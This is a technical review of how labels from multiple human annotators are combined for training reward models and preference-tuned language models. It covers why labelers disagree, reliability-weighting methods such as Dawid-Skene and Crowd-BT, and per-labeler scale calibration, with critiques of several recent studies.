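*HPSv3* (2025), a project on preferences between generated images, used an even stricter rule. In its main labeling effort, 9 to 19 people judged each pair, and only pairs with more than 95% "confidence" between labelers were used for training. If confidence means the share who agreed, one dissenter among 19 was enough to exclude a pair.

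### Why labelers split

Outlier removal makes most sense if the outliers are mistakes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual labels from two datasets that had been publicly released with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four labels each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five labels each, including comparisons that had been excluded.

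"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" calls a comparison "diverging" if labelers disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of comparisons in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Labelers had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons.

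Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging comparisons to work out why people had disagreed. A disagreement could have several causes, so the shares for the different causes add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
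| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because the model says it lacks the ability | 4% | 4% |

In many of the examples, it is easy to see why someone might prefer either response. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. When told to pretend to be a server running the database software PostgreSQL, one model described itself as robust and scalable, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

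Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than labeler error. The examples make this plausible, but the method can't separate the two very well, because the researchers inferred causes from the responses without asking the labelers. If a labeler clicks at random on a pair in which one response is seven times longer, a reader looking for a cause will probably attribute the disagreement to length. The researchers also agreed moderately with each other about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. The taxonomy does show that a developer can't assume dissenting labels are mistakes, because in most of these comparisons there is a sensible reason to choose either response.

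A split can also mean that both responses are fine. For example, the question "When did Malaysia become independent?" can be answered with 1957, which refers to the Federation of Malaya, or 1963, which refers to the formation of Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or not. Each of the 107 prompts had three responses, judged by three people. For 79% of the prompts, more than one response was accepted by at least two people, so choosing a single winner would have discarded another response with majority support.

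Random acceptance at the same overall rate would produce a figure close to that 79%. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and if they had accepted each one at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported responses. The study therefore shows that people find most responses acceptable. The 79% is no evidence that they share coherent reasons for accepting them, though some participants' written explanations do provide such evidence. The study also exposes a gap in ordinary preference labels, which can't distinguish a good response that narrowly lost from one that nobody would accept, and no rule for combining labels can restore that information.

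### Reward models on split comparisons

By the arithmetic above, keeping every label should make a reward model less decisive. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, some on majority labels and others on all individual labels, and checking them on 500 new comparisons from each dataset.

The reward model trained on every label was less confident than the one trained on majority labels. On MultiPref comparisons where labelers agreed, the average probability it predicted for its favored response was 0.67, compared with 0.79 for the majority-label model. Confidence was also lower on comparisons that most labelers had called a tie, at 0.58 compared with 0.66. On comparisons where labelers split, both models favored one response about as strongly as they did where labelers agreed.

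Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings directly. When they used combined ratings, the model's predictions for two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points where labelers agreed on a preference, 1.22 where they split and 0.86 where they agreed on a tie. The gap for splits was slightly closer to the gap for agreed preferences than to the gap for ties, and it was 1.34 where both sides had strong preferences.

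The researchers also tested whether a small score gap predicted that people would disagree. They measured this with AUROC, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Every standard model they tried scored between 0.40 and 0.49, including two much larger reward models that were among the best available at the time. Training on all the labels made no consistent difference.

The best-fitting gap of 0.41 for a 3-to-2 vote applies to comparisons the model has trained on. To give a small gap to a new comparison, the model has to predict from the text that people will disagree about it, and about 10,000 comparisons may not be enough to learn that. If longer answers usually win, the model will score the longer answer about the necklace higher too.

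A reward gap of zero is the best fit both when all labelers are indifferent and when half strongly prefer one response and half the other. A developer who sees only the gap can't tell these cases apart, and more data wouldn't help. Zhang and colleagues instead propose a reward model that also predicts how much opinions vary.

### Testing the rules against each other

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare the rules most directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, using a five-point scale. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, with about three people rating each response. On average across the five qualities, people gave different ratings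 to the same response 85% of the time.

The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to tune seven small language models with direct preference optimization, which does not use a separate reward model. All seven had been modified to remove or weaken their safety training. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then graded the toxicity of their answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the average reduction in toxicity compared with the models before tuning.

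| Rule | Reduction in toxicity | Toxicity ratings left after combining |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | 0.229 | 1,761 |
| Most common rating | 0.158 | 1,761 |
| One rating at random | 0.146 | 1,761 |
| Full consensus only | 0.039 | Roughly 260 |

(The last count is an estimate from the 85% rate of disagreement.)

Ali and colleagues emphasize that keeping all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote, and they conclude that disagreement carries useful information. This conclusion is hard to accept as it stands because the methods used different amounts of training data. Keeping all ratings provides three times as many labels as majority vote, and the consensus rule leaves less than a twentieth as many. The experiment had no control trained on 260 randomly chosen responses to match the consensus set, so consensus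 may have done poorly only because it had so little data.

The result for random selection also counts against their explanation. Picking one rating at random preserves minority opinions in proportion, as keeping every rating does. If toxicity fell because dissenters were included, random selection should have done well, but it came fourth. The obvious difference between the two rules is that keeping every rating gives more labels.

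Averaging and majority vote are the closest to a like-for-like comparison, because both leave one rating per response. Averaging reduced toxicity by 45% more than majority vote did, but some of that difference probably comes from using majority vote on a five-point scale. If three people give ratings of 2, 4 and 5, there is no majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random. The average is 3.67, which rounds to 4. With so few raters and so many possible ratings, majority vote must often have meant picking one person's rating at random, which would explain why it did about as well as random selection. Five labelers choosing between two responses can't tie, so the advantage of averaging may not carry over to ordinary preference labels.

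The pattern could also come from reduced noise rather than the value of dissent. If each rating is a noisy measurement of the same thing, the average of three is more accurate than any one of them. Keeping all three as separate examples has a similar effect during training. Under either explanation, averaging would beat majority vote here, so the experiment doesn't show which is right.

The outcome measure is also narrow. Lower toxicity is a reasonable goal for models that have lost their safety training, but a model can become less toxic by becoming bland, and the experiment on combination rules didn't measure whether answers remained helpful. On general knowledge, four of the seven models scored higher after training on all ratings than after training on majority ratings, and three scored lower.

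The AI grader agreed with human experts 85% of the time in a check of 50 responses. A grader that is too harsh or too lenient on everything wouldn't change the ranking of the rules, but one that favors a particular style could. The grader also replaces the raters' varied opinions with a single one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on MultiPref, an AI judge picked a winner about as often when people were divided (74% of comparisons) as when they agreed on a preference (73%). The seven models all learned from the same ratings, so their consistent results show that the finding doesn't depend on one model, but not that it would hold with different raters or topics.

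### Easy and hard comparisons

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that kept the amount of data equal. It used comparisons of summaries that OpenAI had collected in 2020, some with more than 20 labels. All 22 people chose the same summary in one comparison, and the vote was 11 to 11 in another. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each, one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a mixture of levels and one selected at random.

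The reward model trained on mixed-agreement data was the most accurate on new comparisons, and the one trained on low-agreement data was clearly the worst. The one trained on high-agreement data was still good, which makes it more likely that the consensus rule did badly in Ali and colleagues' experiment because it left so little data.

Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends largely on how much the two responses differ in quality. Comparisons with near-total agreement are mostly easy ones, in which one response is obviously bad, so a reward model trained only on them may learn superficial signs of quality. A developer who keeps only unanimous comparisons therefore selects for easy comparisons as well as reliable labels.

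Mixing levels of agreement had a cost, though. The researchers compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect match:

| Quality rated by experts | High-agreement training | Mixed-agreement training |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Relevance | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Fluency | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Factual consistency with the article | 0.75 | 0.35 |

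The mixed set was much better for structure and choice of content but much worse for factual consistency, so a developer who cares most about accuracy could reasonably prefer the high-agreement set. The random set was very similar to the mixed one, which gives little reason to design a mixture deliberately. The study covers only summarization, and it tests which comparisons to include, not how to combine the labels on each one.

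Later work has tried to use the size of the split in training instead of using it to select comparisons. Since most datasets have only one label per comparison, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had a language model supply ten artificial votes for each. They turned the votes into a margin:

m = |votes for A − n/2| / (n/2)

Here n is the number of votes. A unanimous vote gives m = 1, an even split gives 0, and a 3-to-2 split gives 0.2. The reward model then trains with m in the loss, as Meta's did for Llama 2.

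To test the method, three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each response in 150 comparisons. On the 106 comparisons with several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On the 44 with one correct answer, it barely changed, from 0.802 to 0.799. Results got worse on two of the six sources of comparisons, but each source supplied only 25 comparisons, too few for the individual changes to mean much.

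The margin also works differently from a soft label when the votes split evenly. A soft label of 0.5 would pull the two scores together, but a margin of zero leaves the ordinary loss, which still rewards an ever larger gap in favor of the response the original labeler chose. The formula also uses only the size of the split, so ten artificial votes against the labeler's choice produce the same margin as ten votes for it, and in both cases training pushes hardest toward that choice.

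## Weighting labelers by estimated reliability

Most rules for combining labels ignore who gave each one. A developer with labeler IDs has another option, which is to give more weight to people who are usually right. Suppose three labelers compare two answers about the safe dose of a drug. The first, who is right 90% of the time, chooses A. The other two, who are each right 60% of the time, choose B. A majority vote would pick B, but the probability of getting exactly these labels is

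- 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is the better answer
- 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is the better answer

If A and B started with even odds, the probability that A is better is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8. In effect, each vote has a weight of log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)). The weight is 2.20 for the first labeler and 0.41 for each of the others, so six of the weaker labelers would have to agree to outvote the stronger one.

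This weighting assumes that labelers make mistakes independently and that the developer knows how accurate each labeler is. The second assumption is odd, because a developer who had correct labels to measure accuracy against wouldn't need the labelers.

### Accuracy without an answer key

A developer can estimate labelers' accuracies from how often they agree with each other. Two labelers with accuracies p and q agree with probability (1 + (2p − 1)(2q − 1))/2. In the example, the strong labeler agrees with each weak one on 58% of comparisons, and the weak ones agree with each other on 52%. A developer who knew only these three agreement rates could calculate the accuracies, because 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 are the only values above one half that fit.

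(Accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 fit equally well, if every correct answer is swapped for the wrong one. Nothing in the labels rules this out. A developer has to assume that most labelers are right more often than wrong, or check some answers.)

Real data has more labelers, missing labels and sometimes a third option, such as a tie. The standard method for such data comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which estimated clinicians' error rates when nobody knew the patient's true condition. The data included anaesthetists' ratings of 45 patients' health before surgery.

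The Dawid-Skene model gives each comparison i a hidden true label T_i and each labeler j a confusion matrix, whose entry C_j(t, k) is the probability that the labeler records k when the truth is t. The matrix captures a labeler's biases as well as their accuracy. For example, a labeler who is reluctant to pick a winner will have a high probability of recording a tie whatever the truth is. The model also includes π_t, the share of all comparisons whose true label is t.

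An algorithm called expectation-maximization estimates all of this by alternating between two steps. The expectation step takes the confusion matrices as given and calculates the probability of each possible true label, where k_ij is the label that labeler j gave comparison i:

P(T_i = t) = π_t × Π_j C_j(t, k_ij) / Σ_s [π_s × Π_j C_j(s, k_ij)]

The 0.8 above is one such calculation. The maximization step takes those probabilities as given and marks each labeler's work against them:

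C_j(t, k) = (sum of P(T_i = t) over comparisons that j labeled k) / (sum of P(T_i = t) over all comparisons that j labeled)

It also resets π_t to the average of P(T_i = t). Then the algorithm goes back to the first step. Here is what happens with the three labelers from the example if the algorithm begins by trusting the majority vote (and, for simplicity, uses one accuracy per labeler and even odds):

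| Round | Strong labeler's estimated accuracy | Each weak labeler's estimated accuracy | Probability that the strong labeler is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| End | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The algorithm takes six rounds to favor the strong labeler's judgment over that of the other two. It can converge on a solution that is only locally optimal, so Dawid and Skene's description of it as "slow but sure" slightly overstates its reliability.

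It also does badly with labelers who have labeled few items. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, point out that it often estimates probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. A labeler with an estimated accuracy of 1 has infinite weight, so no number of other labelers can outvote them. Their software uses a weak prior, roughly equivalent to each labeler having already got 60% of eight judgments right. A newcomer who gets their first three judgments right then has an estimated accuracy of about 0.71.

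Weighting labelers by estimated reliability works when each item has a correct label. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) includes a simulation with twelve labelers, two of them wrong more often than right. With five labels per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 94.4% of the true labels, compared with 87.3% for majority vote. After mediocre labelers replaced the two bad ones, Dawid-Skene's lead shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

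### Reliability inside the Bradley-Terry model

Dawid-Skene works out the answer to each comparison separately. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, instead estimate a score s for every item and a reliability η_k for every labeler at the same time. Their model, Crowd-BT, is

P(labeler k chooses i over j) = η_k σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − η_k) σ(s_j − s_i)

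With η_k = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With η_k = 0.5, the probability is always one half, so the labeler's choices have no effect on the scores. With η_k = 0, every choice counts as a vote for the other item. (This η isn't the probability of careful reading from the discussion of screening. Someone who flips a coin on every fifth comparison has an η_k of 0.9.)

In one simulation, 100 labelers of varying reliability compared items whose true order was known. The table shows the share of item pairs that each method ordered correctly.

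| Average reliability | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, trusting everyone at first | Crowd-BT, starting from five known answers per labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| 0.667 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.333 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |

The last row shows the swapped solution. When most labelers were wrong, Crowd-BT produced an almost perfectly backwards ranking, and five known answers per labeler were enough to correct its direction.

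The gain was smaller with real people. Chen and colleagues collected 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents from 624 people, who judged which of two passages was harder to read. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for ordinary Bradley-Terry and 66.9% for taking a majority vote first. These labelers were already fairly good. They also gave only about 20 judgments each on average, and Crowd-BT implausibly rated about half of them as perfect.

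Another approach gives each labeler a slope, β_k:

P(labeler k chooses A) = σ(β_k(r_A − r_B))

A slope of 0 means coin-flipping, and a labeler with a very high slope almost always picks the higher-scored response. The two models disagree about easy comparisons:

| Score gap | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT with η_k = 0.9 | Slope of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
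| 4 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

In Crowd-BT, a labeler still makes mistakes when the answer is obvious, which fits someone who sometimes doesn't read. A per-labeler slope is a better fit for someone who reads everything but struggles with close calls. A model with such slopes scored 68.6% in the reading test, between ordinary Bradley-Terry and Crowd-BT.

Doubling every labeler's slope and halving every score changes no prediction, so the data can show only that one labeler's slope is steeper than another's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating a slope's absolute value requires a reference reward that the developer already knows. Liu, Shi and Sun raise the more practical problem that each labeler has a single slope for all prompts, although a nurse might be very reliable about doses and very unreliable about Python. Some newer models let the slope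 vary with the type of prompt or the labeler's background.

The same mathematics works for panels of AI judges. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) divide each score gap by a number σ_k for judge k, so 1/σ_k is the judge's slope. They fit this method, BT-σ, to the probabilities that judges assign, not only to their choices. With eight small models judging news summaries, BT-σ's rankings had an average correlation of 0.505 with human scores, compared with 0.494 when the judges were treated equally and 0.484 for Crowd-BT. The best single judge reached 0.504, so the other seven added almost nothing, but a developer without human scores wouldn't know which judge was best.

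### Weights from the pattern of agreement

Estimating reliability from agreement rates, as with the three labelers, also works for larger groups. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) does this to train simulated robots from preferences. It records each choice as +1 for A or −1 for B and calculates the covariance between every pair of labelers, which measures how strongly their choices vary together.

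If labelers err independently and A and B are right equally often, the covariance between labelers i and j is (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1), where p_i and p_j are their accuracies. A table of such products has one dominant pattern, its leading eigenvector. With enough labelers, person i's entry in it, v_i, is roughly proportional to 2p_i − 1. The method uses these entries as voting weights:

combined label = sign(Σ_i v_i × label_i)

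This "spectral" method needs no starting guess and takes a few lines of code. But it requires every labeler to judge every comparison, and most InstructGPT comparisons had only one labeler.

Chhan and colleagues tested the method on simulated labelers, most of whom made errors 15% to 40% of the time. Across 300 random crowds of 7, 11 or 15 labelers, it beat majority vote about 90% of the time, usually by less than 4 percentage points. The advantage was larger when labelers varied more in accuracy. The researchers then trained robots on labels from two of the larger crowds. With a crowd for which the spectral labels were about 4 points more accurate, the robots learned noticeably better, and with one for which the two methods were about equally accurate, it made little difference. (The training results average six of ten runs, after dropping the best two and the worst two.)

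### A test on language models

Huang, Zong and colleagues (July 2026) applied Dawid-Skene to MultiPref and HelpSteer2 in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), allows the true label to be A, B or a tie. It drops comparisons whose most probable true label is a tie and trains on the inferred winner of the rest.

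RGPO also multiplies each comparison's loss by a weight. It ignores labelers who recorded a tie and calculates P_A and P_B, the shares of the remaining votes for A and B, counting each labeler in proportion to their estimated reliability. Then

s = 1 + P_A log₂ P_A + P_B log₂ P_B

weight = (1 + tanh(s/λ))/2

Here s is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote. With the default λ of 1, a 3-to-2 vote among equally reliable labelers gets a weight of 0.51, a 4-to-1 vote 0.64 and a unanimous vote 0.88. The adjustment is fairly gentle, and unlike with a soft label, the loss on a 3-to-2 comparison keeps falling as the gap in reward between the two responses grows.

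Huang and colleagues tuned two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with direct preference optimization (DPO) and two variants of it, IPO and SimPO. They then used AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard to measure how often an AI judge preferred the tuned models' answers to those of an older GPT-4. The table shows how much RGPO changed these win rates, in percentage points, across both models and both datasets.

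| Tuning method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.5 to +1.4 | +1.1 to +3.0 | −1.1 to +2.9 |
| IPO | −0.6 to +1.3 | +0.1 to +1.3 | −0.4 to +2.1 |
| SimPO | +0.7 to +16.3 | +2.8 to +11.7 | +1.5 to +20.0 |

RGPO improved 32 of the 36 results. The four losses were small and all involved Qwen. The biggest gain was 20 points, but it still left Llama below its untuned score. Llama scored 36.9% on Arena-Hard before any tuning, SimPO on HelpSteer2 cut that to 6.1%, and RGPO raised it to 26.1%. With DPO and IPO, only 5 of the 24 changes were statistically significant, all of them improvements.

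It isn't clear that weighting labelers caused the improvement. A plain vote produced ties on 12.3% of MultiPref comparisons and 11.7% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, while RGPO produced ties on 29.0% and 31.9%. Since both methods drop ties, RGPO trained on about 19% fewer MultiPref comparisons. (The paper presents shorter training times as a benefit of cleaner data, but with DPO on Llama they also fell by 19%.) When Huang and colleagues removed the reliability estimates and kept the loss weights, most of the gain over DPO disappeared. That gain could have come from better knowledge of who is reliable or from dropping the most disputed comparisons. Distinguishing the two would have required a control that dropped equally many comparisons by vote count alone. Huang and colleagues did try removing labels that labelers had marked as unsure, which gave smaller gains, but this affected only 4% of labels.

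HelpSteer2 gives another reason for doubt. The dataset has no labeler IDs, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of annotations as a labeler, as if one person had given every first annotation and another every second one. The six positions differed in estimated reliability, from 0.479 to 0.699, and in their patterns of scores. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that positions carry useful information about labelers.

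Labeler positions may instead carry information about the comparisons. Nvidia asked for extra labelers when the first three disagreed widely, so later positions occur mostly on disputed responses. Any labeler would look less reliable on those responses, because a confusion matrix doesn't account for how hard a comparison is. The HelpSteer2 results can show that the whole procedure selects useful training data, but not that it identified reliable people. DPO gained about as much on HelpSteer2 as on MultiPref, which has real IDs, and this suggests that identifying reliable people may not matter much.

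Even when labeler IDs are real, low reliability scores need careful interpretation. Huang and colleagues found that most of the very low scores on MultiPref belonged to people who had labeled very few comparisons.

### When a minority view looks like a mistake

All these methods measure a labeler's reliability by agreement with an inferred truth, and on matters of taste the inferred truth is whatever most labelers prefer. Suppose 80 of every 100 comparisons have a right answer, and the other 20 are between cautious and blunt advice. Seven in ten labelers prefer cautious advice, and the rest prefer blunt advice. All of them read carefully and record their real view 95% of the time.

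The cautious labelers will have an estimated accuracy of about 95%, and the blunt ones 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77%. A labeler who prefers caution but answers 40% of comparisons at random will also have 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77%.

With the weights from the drug example, each blunt labeler's vote counts for 41% of a cautious labeler's, even on drug doses, where the blunt labelers are just as accurate. When ten labelers split seven to three over tone, the minority's weighted share is 15% instead of 30%, and the best-fitting score gap roughly doubles, from 0.85 to 1.74. Dawid-Skene goes much further and puts the odds that the cautious answer is "true" at over 20 million to one. These odds come from assuming that one answer must be correct and that seven people are unlikely to be wrong together, so they don't measure how many people like caution.

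If every comparison were about tone, the blunt labelers would match the majority only 5% of the time, and Crowd-BT would treat their votes mostly as evidence for caution. A similar problem appeared in a simulation by Chhan and colleagues, in which 11 labelers wanted a robot to run fast and 4 wanted it to jump high. The two groups received weights with opposite signs. This can help detect minorities, as Chhan and colleagues point out, but a negative weight in the voting formula also turns a vote for jumping into a vote against it.

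*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that Dawid-Skene treated legitimate disagreement as rater incompetence in real safety ratings from DICES, a dataset that identifies each rater. As a result, the model became too confident that items were unsafe. The paper also acknowledges that the model is working as intended if the items have a true label.

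That reply is partly right, because a developer should want careless and badly informed labelers to count for less when the question is whether a dose is safe. Huang and colleagues say that their hidden true preference isn't meant to force one correct answer, but their formula can explain a dissenting label only as an error. Preference datasets also mix factual questions, such as whether a dose is safe, with matters of taste, such as tone. A developer could avoid much of the damage by estimating reliability from comparisons with checkable answers and applying it only to comparisons of that kind.

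Some disagreement would remain even among perfectly reliable labelers, as *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) points out, and more labels of the same kind don't separate it from error. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this for labelers who don't always pay attention. Whatever scores a developer proposes, some set of default habits would make them fit the observed choices exactly. A bigger reward model doesn't help either. The developer needs different data, and in the example several kinds would work:

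| Measurement | Careful labeler who prefers bluntness | Labeler who flips a coin on 40% of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority view | 77% | 77% |
| Same answer when a comparison is repeated | 91% | 65% |
| Correct on questions with known answers | 95% | 77% |
| Agreement on tone with another labeler of the same type | 91% | 65% |

Repeated questions distinguish the careful labeler from the coin-flipper most clearly. Questions with known answers also work if they avoid the disputed topic, since the careful labeler would fail a test question about tone. More than a handful are needed, because the coin-flipper would get five out of five right 27% of the time.

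The last row relies on group structure. People who share a view agree with each other, while careless people disagree with everyone, including other careless people. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) uses this difference to group labelers by agreement and model each group, instead of using one majority label. In a larger simulation, with 110 labelers who wanted speed and 40 who wanted height, Chhan and colleagues recovered the two groups from their choices alone. Combining labels within each group then gave error rates of about 1% for the minority and zero for the majority.

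Later in the robot's training, the same analysis found only one group. By then the robot's faster runs also had higher jumps, so both groups chose the same clips. A developer can find a minority only if some comparisons would lead its members to choose differently from the majority, and if each person provides enough labels to show the pattern. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a stricter requirement, that labelers must rank three or more responses because choices between two can't identify hidden types of labeler. That presumably applies when each person supplies only a few choices, because Chhan and colleagues found two groups using pairs alone, with each simulated labeler judging 100 of them.

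Finding a group of labelers doesn't show whether to trust their labels. Labelers who all pick the longer response to save time would also form a group, and they could be the majority. Qian and colleagues concede that without some external ground truth, no method of this kind can tell a consistent, biased majority from a minority that is right.

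## Correcting for how each labeler uses the rating scale

Ana and Ben rate chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Ana's ratings average 80 with a standard deviation of 5, and Ben's average 50 with a standard deviation of 20. If Ana gives one answer a 78 and Ben gives a different answer a 60, Ana's rating is higher, but it is slightly below her average, while Ben's is above his.

Scale calibration is meant to make such ratings comparable before a developer combines them. The simplest method, mean-centering, subtracts each labeler's average from that labeler's ratings. A z-score also divides the result by the labeler's standard deviation. Percentile mapping replaces a rating with its position among that labeler's ratings.

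| | Ana's 78 | Ben's 60 | Ana's 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centered | −2 | +10 | +5 |
| Z-score | −0.4 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Percentile, if ratings follow a bell curve | 34th | 69th | 84th |

All three methods put Ben's 60 above Ana's 78, but they treat her 85 differently. Centering assumes that Ana is only more generous and that ten points mean the same to both labelers, so it still ranks Ben's 60 higher. Z-scores assume that Ana also expresses her opinions in a narrower range of ratings, which makes an 85 from her a strong endorsement. Percentile mapping uses only the order of each labeler's ratings, not the distances between them.

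These corrections also change how much influence each labeler has. Suppose both of them rate the same two answers:

| | Ana | Ben | Average rating | Average z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 85 | 55 | 70 | 0.63 |
| Answer B | 78 | 65 | 71.5 | 0.18 |

B has the higher average rating because Ben's ratings vary more than Ana's, but A has the higher average z-score. Z-scores are fairer if Ben just likes to use the whole slider, but they discard some of what he knows if his ratings vary more because he notices differences that Ana misses.

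Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonEdit*, used percentile mapping for about 114,000 AI-written critiques of edited images, which trained labelers had rated on five-point scales. They rejected z-scores because the ratings didn't follow a bell curve. Percentile mapping replaces each rating with its position among that labeler's own ratings. Suppose a lenient labeler gives 25% of critiques a 5 and the rest a 4 or lower. The 5s span 0.75 to 1, so the method assigns them all the midpoint, 0.875. A harsh labeler gives 5% a 5, 15% a 4 and the rest a 3 or lower, so this labeler's 4s span 0.80 to 0.95 and also get 0.875. The team averaged the percentiles across labelers and converted the result to a position on a bell curve, where 0.875 becomes a training target of 1.15. They describe the improvement over raw averages and z-scores as slight.

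They also removed one of their five labelers, who gave high scores to nearly everything. Scale calibration can do little to improve such ratings and can make them worse. If someone gives 98% of critiques a 5 and the rest a 4, each 4 has a z-score of −7.

### When labelers see different responses

Now suppose Ana and Ben would rate every answer identically, but Ana gets answers from a new model and Ben gets answers from an old one. Her ratings are 90, 80, 80 and 70, and his are 60, 50, 50 and 40. Centering turns both lists into 10, 0, 0 and −10. This erases the new model's advantage and ranks the answer Ana rated 70 below the one Ben rated 60. Z-scores and percentile mapping have the same problem. A developer can't tell from the ratings alone whether Ana is more generous than Ben or had better answers to rate.

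Assigning responses at random prevents this on average, and evidence from machine translation suggests normalization can then help. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), a Google team had 13 professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese systems. A formula converted the errors into scores. Three translators scored every system's version of each document, so the researchers could simulate many smaller studies by drawing subsets of the scores. They measured how often repeating a study would preserve every statistically significant difference from the original.

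Z-scores produced the most stable rankings. The gain was often small in well-designed studies, where translators had equal workloads and the same translator scored every system's version of a document. It was larger when workloads were very uneven or when translators scored different mixtures of systems and documents. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend z-scores only weakly. Having one translator score every version of a document mattered more, and roughly doubled stability for English-German.

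Z-scores worked well even though raters scored different mixtures of translations, because the translations were assigned at random and no rater systematically received better ones. A developer who gives medical answers to nurses and poems to writers can't assume the same. The study also measured how stable the rankings were, which doesn't show that they were correct.

Another correction in the study gave more weight to translators who found more errors, on the theory that they were more thorough. It helped less consistently than z-scores, but a labeler who rates harshly may still be more careful than the others.

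Comparing scales is more direct when several labelers have judged the same responses. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the scoring system behind Tournesol, a website where users compare YouTube videos and say which they would recommend more widely. The system calculates separate scores for each user, then uses videos that two users have both compared to align their scales. Suppose Ana's scores for two videos are 1 and 3, and Ben's are 10 and 14. Ben's gap is twice as large, so the system doubles Ana's scores to 2 and 6, then adds 8 to match his. A third video that only Ana has scored, at 2, becomes a 12 on Ben's scale.

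In practice, Solidago takes a robust median over many shared pairs and matches everyone's scale to that of a reference group of up to 100 very active, trusted users. Because the comparison uses only shared videos, it no longer matters if one user mostly watches better videos. A difference of opinion can still look like a difference of scale. For example, if Ana sincerely thinks two videos are nearly equal and Ben thinks they are far apart, the system stretches all her scores.

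Having several labelers rate the same response also costs money. Riley and colleagues found that, on a fixed budget, scoring more documents once gave more stable rankings than scoring half as many twice. A developer could compromise by giving every labeler the same small set of responses and spending the rest of the budget on responses that only one labeler rates.

### Turning ratings into comparisons

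Comparisons avoid part of the problem. Ana's generosity and her use of a narrow range of scores don't affect which of two answers she prefers. It also doesn't matter whether the answers she was given were better overall than Ben's, because she compares them only with each other.

A developer who already has ratings can convert them into comparisons. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) did this for MENTAT, a set of psychiatry questions for testing language models. Eight clinicians rated how valid each of five possible answers was, from 0 to 100, on sliders that started at random positions. Whenever a clinician rated one answer higher than another, by any amount, the researchers recorded a preference for the higher-rated answer. Equal ratings produced no comparison.

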